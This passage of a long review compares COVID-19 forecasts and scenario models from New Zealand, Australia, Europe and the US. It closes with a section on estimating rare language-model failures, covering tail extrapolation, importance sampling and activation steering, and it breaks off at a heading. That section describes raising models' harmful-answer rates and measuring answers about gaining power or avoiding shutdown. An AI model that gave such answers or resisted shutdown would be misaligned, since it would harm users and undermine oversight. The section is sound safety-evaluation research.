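European forecasts followed the same pattern. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) studied 32 countries from March 2021 to March 2022. The ensemble's case forecasts had a typical error 38 per cent below the baseline's at one week but only 10 per cent below at four weeks. For deaths the advantage shrank much less, from 31 to 24 per cent. Deaths follow infections by several weeks, so forecasters can use reported cases as an early signal of deaths, but they have no equally good signal for cases. Sherratt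 and colleagues add that one case typically leads to the next in less than a week, so a case forecast for more than two weeks ahead holds only if transmission and testing stay stable.

Both people and models had difficulty forecasting turning points. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* reports that the hub ensemble and several groups of human forecasters all overshot the peak of 17 July 2021. The ensemble's 90 per cent intervals contained 69 per cent of outcomes. Influenza forecasters had similar trouble. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that in one week of November 2022, the US influenza ensemble's one-week-ahead 95 per cent intervals contained only 29 per cent of outcomes.

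The hubs' results for ensembles also match Australia's. The European hub's ensemble beat 83 per cent of the individual models' scores for cases and 91 per cent for deaths. In the most recent analysis of that hub, *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) recombined its models into ensembles of every possible size for five countries. Most of the benefit came from the first three or four models, and the researchers recommend using about four to six. Choosing the models with the best recent scores brought no consistent gain. In the US, according to *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, weighting models by past performance worked well for deaths, where their relative skill was stable, but less well for cases, where it changed from week to week.

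The European hub's way of combining forecasts may not suit elimination. The hub switched from averaging its models' percentiles to taking their median, because a single extreme forecast could badly distort the average. At four weeks, the average's error for cases was 12 per cent above the baseline's, while the median's was 22 per cent below it. But suppose three models forecast cases in a state that has none, and one gives an outbreak a 10 per cent chance while the other two give it no chance. The median of their 95th percentiles is zero, so the combined forecast leaves out the risk. Australia's method of drawing equally from each team's forecasts would keep it, as a chance of about 3 per cent. This argument rests only on arithmetic, because nobody seems to have compared the two methods on outbreaks that began from zero.

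Forecasting has since moved away from case counts, and the US hub now collects forecasts of hospital admissions. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write and improve forecasting programs for the 2024–25 season. Their selected models had an average error score of 26, against 29 for the hub's ensemble. That test was retrospective and used data as they stood in May 2025, whereas the hub's teams had to forecast from each week's first reports. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* assesses RespiCast, a successor in Europe that forecasts the incidence of influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infection in 26 countries. Neither evaluation covers a territory that has eliminated a disease.

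### Whether case numbers explain the results

Other things changed along with the number of cases, so these results don't establish a general rule that forecasting is easiest at zero cases, hard at one to nine, easier again at ten or more, and hardest in a huge epidemic. The Australian record also contains evidence against such a simple rule.

| Period | Daily cases | Government aim | Testing | Ensemble's intervals |
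| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before Delta | Zero in most states, hundreds in Victoria | Prevent local transmission | High and steady | About right |
| Delta | Low in most states, up to 1,955 in Victoria | Prevent local transmission | High and steady | About right |
| First Omicron wave | Very high | Reopen | Changing fast | Much too narrow |
| Later Omicron waves | High | Reopen | Lower, but tracked by surveys | Slightly too wide |

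Forecasts were well calibrated in Delta's large outbreaks and again in the later Omicron waves, so high counts alone did not make them fail. They did worse in the first Omicron wave, when the variant, immunity, testing and policy all changed within weeks. Moss and colleagues attribute the later improvement to slower growth and decline and to survey data on how many people with symptoms were getting tested. In the United States, where no state had eliminated the virus, coverage was best at low points and worst during rapid growth. The speed of change therefore seems to be a better guide to difficulty than the number of cases.

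Policy affects the results most at low case counts, because Australian governments responded to a handful of cases with contact tracing and sometimes lockdown. A forecast that gave an outbreak a 30 per cent chance might have been correct if the state had done nothing, but scored badly because the state acted. In their weekly reviews, the forecasters counted a miss as a success if it was consistent with the likely effect of a new policy. This is a fair way to judge whether a forecast was useful, but it makes the forecast harder to prove wrong.

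The forecaster's dilemma could also explain part of the dip in skill at one to nine cases, because the 2023 paper groups days by the number of cases that occurred. The low group includes only days when an outbreak stayed small, so forecasts that allowed for growth look too high. Skill was similar when Moss and colleagues grouped days by predicted cases instead, especially at five or more cases, so the grouping is probably not the whole explanation. This check is weaker for one to four cases, where the problem is likely to be worst.

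Forecasts for small populations also test whether chance makes low counts hard to forecast. The US models did worse against the baseline in smaller counties, and Lopez and colleagues suspect that chance is the reason. *Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub's case prediction models* found that errors in one-week-ahead forecasts were 13 per cent higher in areas around small towns than in large metropolitan areas, but only 2 per cent higher at four weeks. The narrowing gap fits the theory reasonably well, because errors in R compound over time and come to dominate in small and large areas alike. Small areas may also have had worse data, which would produce a similar gap.

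A model may seem more accurate than others because it faced easier targets. *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy* examined 181,851 European predictions from 47 models. Some types of model seemed better than others, but the researchers found little systematic difference after adjusting for country, time, forecast horizon and the state of the epidemic. They caution that the sample of independent models was small and the adjustment probably incomplete.

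Simulated epidemics avoid some of these problems because researchers can vary the disease and the public response. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee, 2026) tested 14 models on 324 artificial series of hospitalisations. Accuracy varied with the current rate of transmission, and mechanistic models performed better relative to statistical ones at a 14-day horizon than at a seven-day horizon. The best type of model may well depend on conditions, but a study of hospitalisations offers little guidance on outbreaks of a few cases.

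Comparisons between the Australian teams also need caution. Adelaide's branching process and Melbourne's compartmental model both did very well at zero cases and slightly worse than the ensemble when there were cases, so their results don't suggest that one suited elimination and the other a sustained epidemic. But the teams' overall scores cover different days, because Adelaide left in March 2022 and Defence joined only in August 2021. A fair comparison would score the two kinds of model on the same states and days, give them the same estimates of transmission and testing, and include enough new outbreaks to show which gave better warning.

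## Scenario models for elimination and for sustained epidemics

A forecast of next month's cases takes current policy more or less as given. Officials deciding whether to lock down, shorten quarantine or reopen a border also needed to know the probable effects of each choice. New Zealand's modellers estimated these effects while the country had few or no cases, and American teams did so during a sustained epidemic.

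### Locking down earlier or later

In their study of New Zealand's first outbreak, Binny and colleagues asked what would have happened if the government had acted on different dates. They started a branching process with the real imported cases and ran it 5,000 times for each set of dates. The lockdown always lasted 33 days at Alert Level 4, the strictest, followed by 16 days at Level 3. They counted the virus as eliminated if, five weeks later, nobody in the community had caught it in the previous 30 days.

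| Change to the real dates | Peak daily cases | Total cases | Deaths | Chance of elimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80 | 1,448 | 23 | 66% |
| Lockdown 5 days earlier | 69 | 953 | 14 | 63% |
| Lockdown 5 days later | 108 | 2,373 | 39 | 57% |
| Lockdown 10 days later | 179 | 3,988 | 67 | 38% |
| Lockdown 20 days later | 503 | 11,534 | 200 | 7% |
| Traveller self-isolation 5 days earlier | 79 | 1,422 | 22 | 66% |
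| Border closure 5 days later | 91 | 1,594 | 25 | 55% |
| No lockdown | 47,592 | 1.8 million | 31,905 | 0% |

The totals run to the end of Level 3, except in the last row, which covers the whole epidemic. With the real dates, the model came close to the 1,503 cases and 22 deaths that New Zealand recorded. This is a weak test, because the team used a reproduction number estimated from the same outbreak.

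Locking down earlier slightly lowered the chance of elimination because of a single traveller, who arrived before the lockdown but developed symptoms near the end of Level 4. With an earlier lockdown, this person was most infectious after the country had moved to Level 3, and so infected more people. Without that traveller, the chance of elimination was almost the same for both lockdown dates.

The chance of elimination also depended on R at Level 3, which the team had to assume and set at 0.95. Assuming 0.7 instead raised the chance of elimination by about 14 percentage points, and assuming 1.1 lowered it by about 7. Neither alternative affected the number of deaths by the end of Level 3, and total cases barely changed.

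The 66 per cent figure applies to 18 June 2020, when the estimate based on the run of days without cases was about 95 per cent. The two differ because the scenario figure covers every course the outbreak might have taken under those policies, while the higher one is also based on the 27 days without a case.

In 90 per cent of the simulations without a lockdown, between 31,606 and 32,204 people died. That range greatly understates the real uncertainty because it reflects only chance, which averages out in an epidemic of that size. The estimate of R before lockdown was 1.8, with an interval from 1.44 to 1.94. Putting those limits into the standard equation for the final size of an epidemic gives roughly 24,000 and 34,000 deaths, before allowing for any change in behaviour or overloaded hospitals.

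### Cases that get through quarantine

Once the virus had been eliminated, the main danger was at the border. In *Managing the risk of a COVID-19 outbreak from border arrivals*, Steyn, Plank and colleagues (2021) estimated how often an infected traveller would leave quarantine while still infectious. There were too few such events to estimate the risk by counting them, so the team calculated it from quantities that researchers had measured, such as how long symptoms take to appear and how often a test misses an infection at each stage of infection.

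If travellers took one test before departure and one on arrival, with no quarantine, about half of those infected entered the community. Five days of quarantine with one test reduced this to about a quarter. With 14 days and two tests, the share was about 2 per cent if the virus occasionally spread between guests in quarantine, and zero if it never did. The zero is built into the model, in which nobody is infectious more than 14 days after infection, so a traveller infected before arrival is no longer infectious when they leave.

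Steyn and colleagues point out that intercepting 95 per cent of imported cases would have been good enough for Britain, which had an ongoing epidemic. In New Zealand, however, the remaining 5 per cent could have started an epidemic. Both countries could use the same model, but they would judge its output very differently.

The study also proposed monitoring the hidden risk through the share of quarantine cases found in the second week. That share should be about 17 per cent if guests never infect each other, 19 per cent with moderate spread between guests, and 28 per cent with high spread. About 50 cases would make the gap between 17 and 28 per cent twice its standard error, but the gap between 17 and 19 per cent would need about 1,400. The indicator could therefore reveal a serious failure fairly soon, but not a small one.

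The study also modelled outbreaks that began with an infected border worker. If the worker was the first case detected, usually no more than three other people had caught the virus. If the first case detected was someone else, the expected number was 11 to 26, depending on how readily people got tested. Officials could use these estimates on the day they discovered an outbreak, when they knew little except who had tested positive.

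In *Estimating the impact of control measures to prevent outbreaks of COVID-19*, Wilson, Baker and colleagues (2021) estimated that one flight a day from Australia, with no precautions, would lead to an outbreak every 110 flights on average when Australia had about 74 new cases a day. The wait for the first outbreak ranged from 3 days to 1.1 years, as expected from a constant daily risk of 1 in 110. Neither an outbreak after two weeks nor eight months without one would therefore show that the model was wrong.

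### A more transmissible variant

On 14 February 2021, a variant thought to be 30 to 70 per cent more transmissible appeared in Auckland, with no clear link to the border. Level 3 restrictions had been enough to end the previous August's outbreak. *Effect of COVID-19 variants with increased transmission rates* (Harvey, Maclaren and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the same restrictions would be enough to end an outbreak of the new variant.

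They used a network model that represents each of New Zealand's roughly five million people separately and places them in homes, workplaces, schools and community events. Each simulation began with one infected person in Auckland. Level 3 began when testing found the first case, and contact tracers then had some chance of reaching each contact. In this model, R results from who meets whom and how well tracing works, rather than being set as an input, which lets modellers study tracing in more detail than a simple branching process allows.

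With the old variant, 95 per cent of detected outbreaks ended within 200 days of the first infection. With a variant 50 per cent more transmissible, only 40 per cent did, though most of the rest didn't grow quickly. The median R under Level 3 was 0.75 for the old variant, at which infections halve in about two weeks, and 0.97 for the new one, at which halving takes nearly four months. A deterministic model would show both outbreaks declining, and an official might miss how much longer the restrictions would have to last with the new variant.

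The result depended strongly on how soon testing found the outbreak.

| Infections when first detected | Old variant eliminated | New variant eliminated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–10 | 100% | 86% |
| 11–20 | 93% | 56% |
| 21–50 | 93% | 39% |
| 51–100 | 93% | 9% |
| More than 100 | 100% (very few runs) | 5% |

Better contact tracing raised the overall elimination rate for the new variant only from 40 to 47 per cent. The model may also have overestimated how well large outbreaks could be controlled, because it set no limit on how many contacts tracers could reach.

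The report is dated 18 April, after the February outbreak had ended, and that success is compatible with almost any of these percentages. In August, even Level 4 failed to eliminate Delta, which was more transmissible still. That failure fits the report's general warning but doesn't test the model's figures for Level 3.

### One vaccination model in two forms

In 2021, New Zealand's modellers built two versions of an age-structured vaccination model. One was a deterministic compartmental model for the whole population, and the other was a branching process for small outbreaks. Both used the same 16 age groups, contact rates and vaccine assumptions, so comparing them shows unusually clearly what a change of model adds.

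The team used the shared inputs to calculate what share of the total population, including children, the country would need to vaccinate before it could drop all other controls and still keep R below one. If each case would infect 3 people in an unvaccinated population, the share was 74 per cent. At 4.5, roughly the figure for the Alpha variant, it was 91 per cent. At 6, roughly the figure for Delta, it was close to 100 per cent, which was not achievable in practice. The team also used the deterministic form to simulate two years with open borders and five infected, unvaccinated arrivals a day, and counted the resulting infections, hospital admissions and deaths. Vaccinating older people first greatly reduced admissions and deaths but did little to slow the spread, because older people have fewer contacts.

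The branching process simulated an outbreak starting from one infected person, both before and after testing detected it. It estimated the number of infections at detection, the chance that the outbreak would end before reaching 1,000 infections, the time until elimination and the number of hospital admissions. In an unvaccinated population, with only case isolation and contact tracing, the outbreak ended before 1,000 infections about 60 per cent of the time at a reproduction number of 3, and about 40 per cent of the time at 6. Isolation and tracing cut the reproduction numbers by 44 per cent, to about 1.7 and 3.4, both still above 1, so a deterministic model would have predicted growth in both cases.

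The team also calculated that isolation and tracing would be enough to bring R below one at coverage of 47, 66 and 78 per cent of the population for the three reproduction numbers. For Alpha, a government could therefore aim for 91 per cent coverage to do without any other controls, or 66 per cent to stop outbreaks with isolation and tracing but no lockdown. Both targets come from average reproduction numbers, so comparing them doesn't require a random model. The team needed the branching process to estimate the chance that a particular outbreak would end, how large it would be when found and how long controls would last.

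A vaccinated country with R below one would still have local cases if infected travellers kept arriving. Each infected arrival causes R/(1 − R) further cases on average, or 19 if R is 0.95. Five such arrivals a day would eventually produce about 95 local cases a day. The average is useful for planning hospital beds, but it doesn't show that most arrivals would infect few people or none, while a few would start large clusters.

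The model forms also differed in their assumptions about the health system. In the branching process, testing and tracing stayed equally effective however many cases there were, which is reasonable for a small outbreak. The team thought tracing was extremely unlikely to work that well if many outbreaks began at once, as they had in March 2020. Modelling a large epidemic therefore meant changing the tracing assumption as well as the mathematics.

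### Moving from elimination to mitigation

As New Zealand prepared to give up elimination in late 2021, Vattiato and colleagues compared policies that differed in how many cases the government would tolerate before tightening restrictions. In a simulated year, a medium tolerance led to about 7,600 hospital admissions and 1,100 deaths. A low tolerance cut both by nearly two thirds but almost tripled the time in lockdown.

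They also derived a simple formula for how much infected travellers matter. Suppose a government tightens restrictions whenever new infections exceed a tolerated number i per day and loosens them when infections fall below it. The share of time under strict measures is then

p = (R₁ − 1 + b/i) / (R₁ − R₂)

Suppose the reproduction number is 1.2 under looser rules (R₁) and 0.6 under strict rules (R₂), and let b be the number of infected arrivals per day. If b is 0, the country spends a third of its time under strict rules. If b is 10, that share rises only to 35 per cent if the government tolerates 1,000 infections a day, but to 75 per cent if it tolerates 40.

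The full simulations showed the same pattern. Raising the number of infected arrivals from 5,000 to 20,000 a year increased total infections from 32,000 to 46,000 under a very low tolerance, but only from 553,000 to 554,000 under a medium tolerance. Border data are therefore essential when infections are near zero and almost irrelevant in a large epidemic, even when one model covers both. The exception, as Vattiato and colleagues note, is a traveller who brings in a new variant. Omicron arrived soon afterwards, and the team had to change the reproduction number, vaccine protection and severity in its model.

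Australia faced the same transition. *COVID-19 vaccine coverage targets to inform reopening plans* (Conway, Walker and colleagues, 2023) describes the modelling behind its national plan of July 2021. Vaccination was bringing case numbers down in Europe and North America, but few people in Australia had caught the virus, so any reopening there would increase cases, illness and deaths. The government wanted to know what level of vaccination would keep the increase manageable.

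The team linked three models: one for vaccine deliveries, one that simulated infection in individuals of different ages, and one for hospital care. They started with Delta's transmission potential, which they put at 6.32 before contact tracing or added restrictions. They had found that tracing at its best, in New South Wales when cases were few, cut transmission by 54 per cent, and that tracing at the peak of Victoria's 2020 wave cut it by 43 per cent. Tracing would therefore lower 6.32 to 2.9 or 3.6. Vaccination and restrictions would then have to cut the remaining transmission by 66 or 72 per cent to stop growth. The team based its assumptions about a widespread epidemic on Australia's smaller outbreaks because the country had not experienced a widespread one.

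Conway and colleagues concluded that at least 60 per cent of adults needed vaccination before the virus became established, and that some restrictions and contact tracing would have to continue. Some of the main scenarios began with 1,000 to 4,500 cases, according to *Modelling the potential acute and post-acute burden of COVID-19*, which made fade-out practically impossible. The team's simulation of individuals was therefore probably more useful for tracking age and vaccination than for capturing chance events early in an outbreak.

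*Public Health Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic in Australia* criticises the national plan for counting people towards coverage on the day they were vaccinated, when the modelling behind it counted them about two weeks later, once they were protected. If coverage is rising by half a percentage point a day, the two counts differ by about seven points, which matters when the choice is between coverage of 60, 70 and 80 per cent.

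### The US Scenario Modeling Hub

The United States used scenarios to plan for months of continuing infection. Its COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, founded in December 2020, asked several teams to project weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths under the same assumptions. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) assessed 14 published rounds of these projections in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*. Each round included four to nine teams and covered 12 to 52 weeks. Many of the evaluators had taken part in the hub.

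Nearly every round had four scenarios, made by combining two uncertain factors at two levels each. For example, a round might combine high or low vaccine uptake with a more or less transmissible variant. The organisers usually chose levels they expected to fall on either side of the true value. Most teams used compartmental models, and the hub combined their results into an ensemble.

The evaluators could check 19 of the 28 factors against later data, and the true value fell between the two assumed levels for 14 of those 19. They found no suitable data for checking assumptions about restrictions on daily life. In half of the rounds, a variant not anticipated in the scenarios became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. The organisers cancelled another round before publication because Omicron had already made it obsolete.

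To score the projections, Howerton and colleagues dropped the weeks after an unanticipated variant took over. For each remaining week they chose the scenario closest to what happened, or two if they could not tell which was closer. This left 31 per cent of all scenario-weeks. That share doesn't measure how often reality matched a scenario, because choosing one scenario out of four would give 25 per cent, and choosing two would give 50 per cent, even if all four were poor.

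In the selected weeks, the ensemble's 95 per cent intervals contained 78 to 80 per cent of outcomes, while a typical single model's contained roughly 40 per cent. The ensemble's error scores were 39 to 58 per cent better than those of a model that held cases, admissions and deaths at their current levels. Compared with four-week forecasts, its scores were 41 to 48 per cent worse for cases and admissions and about twice as bad for deaths. The forecasts had newer data for most weeks, but the projections benefited because evaluators chose the best-matching scenario afterwards.

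Rising numbers were the hardest to project. The ensemble identified only 24 per cent of increases, though hospitals need advance warning of increases most.

Realistic assumptions did not guarantee good projections. The hub's assumptions bracketed Delta's transmissibility, but its projections missed the timing and size of the wave, partly because vaccine protection waned unexpectedly fast. For the first Omicron wave, all the assumptions bracketed the actual values, and the projections were unusually good, beating even the four-week forecasts for cases and admissions. The teams had early data from South Africa, and Omicron's ability to infect people with existing immunity made differences between places less important. Australia's forecasters did worst in the same wave, so the difficulty of predicting Omicron did not depend on the variant alone.

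The next round's projections were poor. Howerton and colleagues suspect this was partly because low incidence gave the teams little information for fitting their models. A lull in a sustained epidemic can therefore create the same problem that New Zealand and Australia had for months.

### How governments used the models

Covid-19 Modelling Aotearoa's *End of contract report* (2023) describes how the purpose of the New Zealand group's models changed twice. In March 2020 the group used them to warn officials about the scale of the threat. Through 2020 and 2021 the models supported elimination and the vaccine rollout, and in 2022 and 2023 they informed mitigation and hospital planning.

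Te Ao Māori News' *Government releases first Royal Commission Covid-19 report* (2024) quotes the New Zealand inquiry as having seen no evidence that modelling for the late-2021 decisions on ending lockdowns included waning vaccine protection. Modellers added it from early 2022. Conway and colleagues also left out waning in their Australian model, expecting it to matter little over the period they studied. The American hub's failure during the Delta wave suggests this assumption was risky, although Australians had been vaccinated later, so their protection was more recent.

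The second gap was in the policy. According to The Spinoff, the inquiry found that when the prime minister hinted at a change on 4 October 2021, she did not clearly name the goal that would replace elimination. Modellers can compare a low and a medium tolerance for cases, but they can't say which one a government should choose.

According to Science Media Centre's *Covid inquiry phase two*, the Royal Commission's second report recommended better public health and economic modelling, and said that future governments should present elimination as temporary. University of Auckland's *Covid lessons point to need for better modelling* (2026) adds that the models revealed much less about economic and social consequences than about infections. The lockdown-timing study, for example, did not weigh health against economic costs, because every lockdown it modelled lasted seven weeks and so would have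 had about the same direct cost. It noted that a failed elimination might have required a second lockdown, but did not estimate the cost of one.

### Checking a scenario that never happened

| Model | Question | Structure | Main output | Possible check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lockdown timing | What if the government had acted on other dates? | Branching process | Deaths, chance of elimination | The outbreak that happened |
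| Quarantine | How often will infected travellers get out? | Branching process | Risk per infected arrival | Share of cases found in week two |
| New variant | Will Level 3 end an outbreak? | Network of individuals | Chance of elimination | Later outbreaks under Level 3 |
| Vaccination, small outbreaks | Can tracing stop an outbreak? | Branching process | Size at detection, chance of ending | Size of real outbreaks when found |
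| Vaccination, whole population | What coverage permits reopening? | Deterministic compartmental | Infections, admissions, deaths | The epidemic after reopening |
| Australian reopening | What coverage keeps illness manageable? | Simulated individuals | Hospital and intensive care use | The epidemic after reopening |
| US hub | What will happen under each of four scenarios? | Mostly compartmental | Weekly cases, admissions, deaths | Weeks when a scenario was close |

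A common objection is that nobody can score a scenario whose assumptions never held. The American evaluation is the most serious attempt to answer this objection, but it only partly succeeds. If the models were sound and the evaluators had correctly identified the most realistic scenarios, those scenarios should have scored best, and they did in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the others, projections scored at least as well for a less realistic scenario or for a later week, when the scenario's assumptions no longer held, so some projections were accurate even though their assumptions were wrong.

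As a better test, Howerton and colleagues suggest rerunning the original models with the vaccination rates and variants that actually occurred. Any remaining error would then come mainly from the model. For the test to be fair, the teams would have to leave everything else in the model unchanged, since they would now know the outcome.

A model that projects deaths perfectly might still misjudge how many deaths a policy prevents, which is what officials asked. Suppose a model projects 80 deaths with a booster campaign and 100 without one. The government runs the campaign and 80 people die. The projection for the campaign was exact, but if 82 people would have died without boosters, the model exaggerated their benefit tenfold. Only one of the two policies happens, so researchers have to check the difference in some other way, such as by comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

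Forecasts under elimination are also hard to judge because a successful response removes the evidence of the danger it averted. Moss and colleagues suggest that the greatest value of Australia's forecasts during Delta may have been to show how fast cases could grow if nobody stopped them. If governments acted on such a forecast, it would look too high afterwards, just as it would if the modeller had exaggerated the danger.

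New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre recommends judging elimination against what would probably have happened under the approach most countries took. Other countries provide evidence that the virus could cause large epidemics, but Binny and colleagues warn that differences in testing, local conditions and the severity of early outbreaks make direct comparisons unreliable. A country may also have locked down late because its outbreak was already large when discovered.

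A counterfactual is less credible the further it departs from observed events. New Zealand's cases were growing before the lockdown and fell during it, so it takes little extrapolation to conclude that a five-day delay would have meant more cases. Estimating the effect of a 20-day delay takes more, and the true result might have been worse than the model's 200 deaths, because contact tracing would have been overwhelmed. The estimate of 31,905 deaths in an uncontrolled epidemic depends on people behaving in much the same way through months of mounting deaths. It is therefore poor evidence of exactly how many people the lockdown saved, though it is good evidence that the epidemic would have been a disaster without controls.

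## Experiments that estimate rare AI failures from limited testing

New Zealand's modellers had to judge how much a run of days without cases proved. AI developers face a similar question when a model has no failures in a safety test. ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). A failure that occurs once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day, but a test of 1,000 messages would miss it 99.9 per cent of the time.

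By the same 3/p rule as for rare outbreaks, 1,000 independent trials without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent, which at ChatGPT's volume would still allow 7.5 million failures a day. Measuring the rate takes more trials than bounding it. The relative standard error of a directly measured rate p is about 1/√(pN) for N trials, so reducing it to 10 per cent takes about 100 observed failures. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that this means about 10¹¹ trials for a one-in-a-billion failure. Researchers have tried to reduce the number of trials needed by extracting more information from answers that did not fail, or by making failures more frequent and correcting for the increase.

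### Elicitation probability

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally sampling each token at random from a probability distribution. The same query can therefore produce a safe answer one time and a harmful one another time. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that one sampled answer shows a specified unwanted behaviour.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how much a test can miss when it collects only one answer per request. They gave 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. For each request, each model first produced one answer by always choosing the most likely next token, then produced 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

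| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged which answers were harmful. Even if it wrongly flagged only one harmless answer in 10,000, it would produce at least one false alarm for 63 per cent of requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge's false-alarm rate was lower than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

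### Extrapolating from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used elicitation probabilities to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they tested the company's Claude models. They mainly forecast the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among all the queries a model will receive.

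The method starts by measuring the elicitation probability p of every test query and converting it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, implies that for many distributions the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line at high scores:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set S to 1/n, found the score at that point on the line, and converted it back to a probability.

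The straight line means that each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of p by the same proportion. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-worst query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst has 10⁻⁴. Moving from the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 1,000 cuts the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line continues, the exponent will be about 2.7 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.8 for the worst of 100,000. That last query would produce the unwanted behaviour about 1.7 per cent of the time, even though the tester may never have seen it happen.

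The straight line is an assumption, because extreme value theory allows three shapes for the tail of a distribution and only the Gumbel gives a straight line here. Jones and colleagues argue for this assumption partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training.

### How accurate the extrapolations were

For the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries seeking information about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Sampling thousands of answers to every query would have taken a lot of compute, so the team mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the information, which can be computed directly from the tested model's token probabilities. They then divided the queries into test and deployment sets and compared each forecast with the highest probability for any query in the deployment set.

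Jones and colleagues used tests of 900 queries to make forecasts for deployments of 90,000. In misuse cases, 86 per cent of these forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72 per cent did. The average error across all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the remaining 28 per cent must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of more than 1,000.

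The team compared the tail method with a log-normal fit, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so depends mainly on ordinary queries. The log-normal forecasts were too low 72 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the tail method. An unbiased method would be too low half the time. The tail method therefore tends to overestimate, which is the safer error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

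Testing more ordinary queries does little to improve a forecast if the fitted curve has the wrong tail. In a second task, the team forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability would exceed a threshold such as 0.5. As the test grew from 100 queries to 1,000, the log-normal method's average error rose from 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude, while the tail method's fell from 0.84 to 0.76.

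A third quantity, the aggregate risk, is the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of eliciting a failure, no single query looks dangerous, but the chance of at least one failure is 86 per cent. The tail method's forecasts of aggregate risk were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal method.

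The team also tested behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and asked multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error in the worst-case probability was 0.05 for the tail method and 0.12 for the log-normal fit. Where no tested prompt had made the unwanted answer the more likely one, the errors were 0.14 for the tail method and 0.18 for the log-normal fit. The tail method's advantage was much smaller in these cases, which are the ones where a developer needs a forecast.

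All these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The experiments made this true by drawing both sets from the same pool. The deployment sets were at most a thousand times larger than the test sets, but forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating a millionfold. The forecasts had no uncertainty ranges, although a line through ten points can easily be wrong. In the threshold task, averaging the forecasts from many random test sets halved the error, so much of the error came from which queries happened to be in each test set.

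### Making failures more frequent

Importance sampling estimates a rare probability by sampling from a different distribution in which the event is common. The tester alters the model so that it fails often, then gives each failure a weight that corrects for the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, let q(x) be the same for the altered model, and let h(x) be 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if not. Then

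P(failure) = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the altered model's answers, counting each failure as p(x)/q(x) and every other answer as zero. The two sides are equal if the altered model can produce every failure the original can.

Suppose a model has only two harmful answers to a query, with a combined probability of 1 in 10,000. A tester could alter the model evenly or unevenly.

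| Harmful answer | Original probability | Even alteration | Weight | Uneven alteration | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.00004 |
| B | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 8 |

If the tester samples 500 answers from the original model, there is a 95 per cent chance of seeing no failures. The same number of answers from the evenly altered model would include about 250 failures, each with a weight of 0.0002. Adding these weights and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct failure rate, with a standard error of about 4.5 per cent of that rate. Direct sampling would need five million answers to be that precise.

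The unevenly altered model also produces about 250 failures, but in nearly every run they are all answer A. The estimate is then 0.00002, five times too low, and a tester can't detect the error from the sample. In about one run in 200, the sample includes answer B and the estimate jumps to 0.016, 160 times too high. The average over many runs is exactly right, so the method is unbiased even though almost every run gives an estimate that is too low.

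Angell and colleagues made their altered models by activation steering. They averaged a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) over harmful examples and over harmless ones, then added the difference between the two averages to the model's activations while it generated text. To keep the altered model close to the original, they blended the two models or switched back to the original after the first few tokens. They used an automatic search to choose the settings.

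The method matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. This reduction is useful but much smaller than the ten-thousandfold gain in the example, probably because steering does not raise the probability of all harmful answers equally. The comparison also left out queries for which 10,000 direct samples had found no failures, so it provides little evidence about how well the method estimates probabilities much below 1 in 10,000. The method also requires access to a model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

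### Rewording a query

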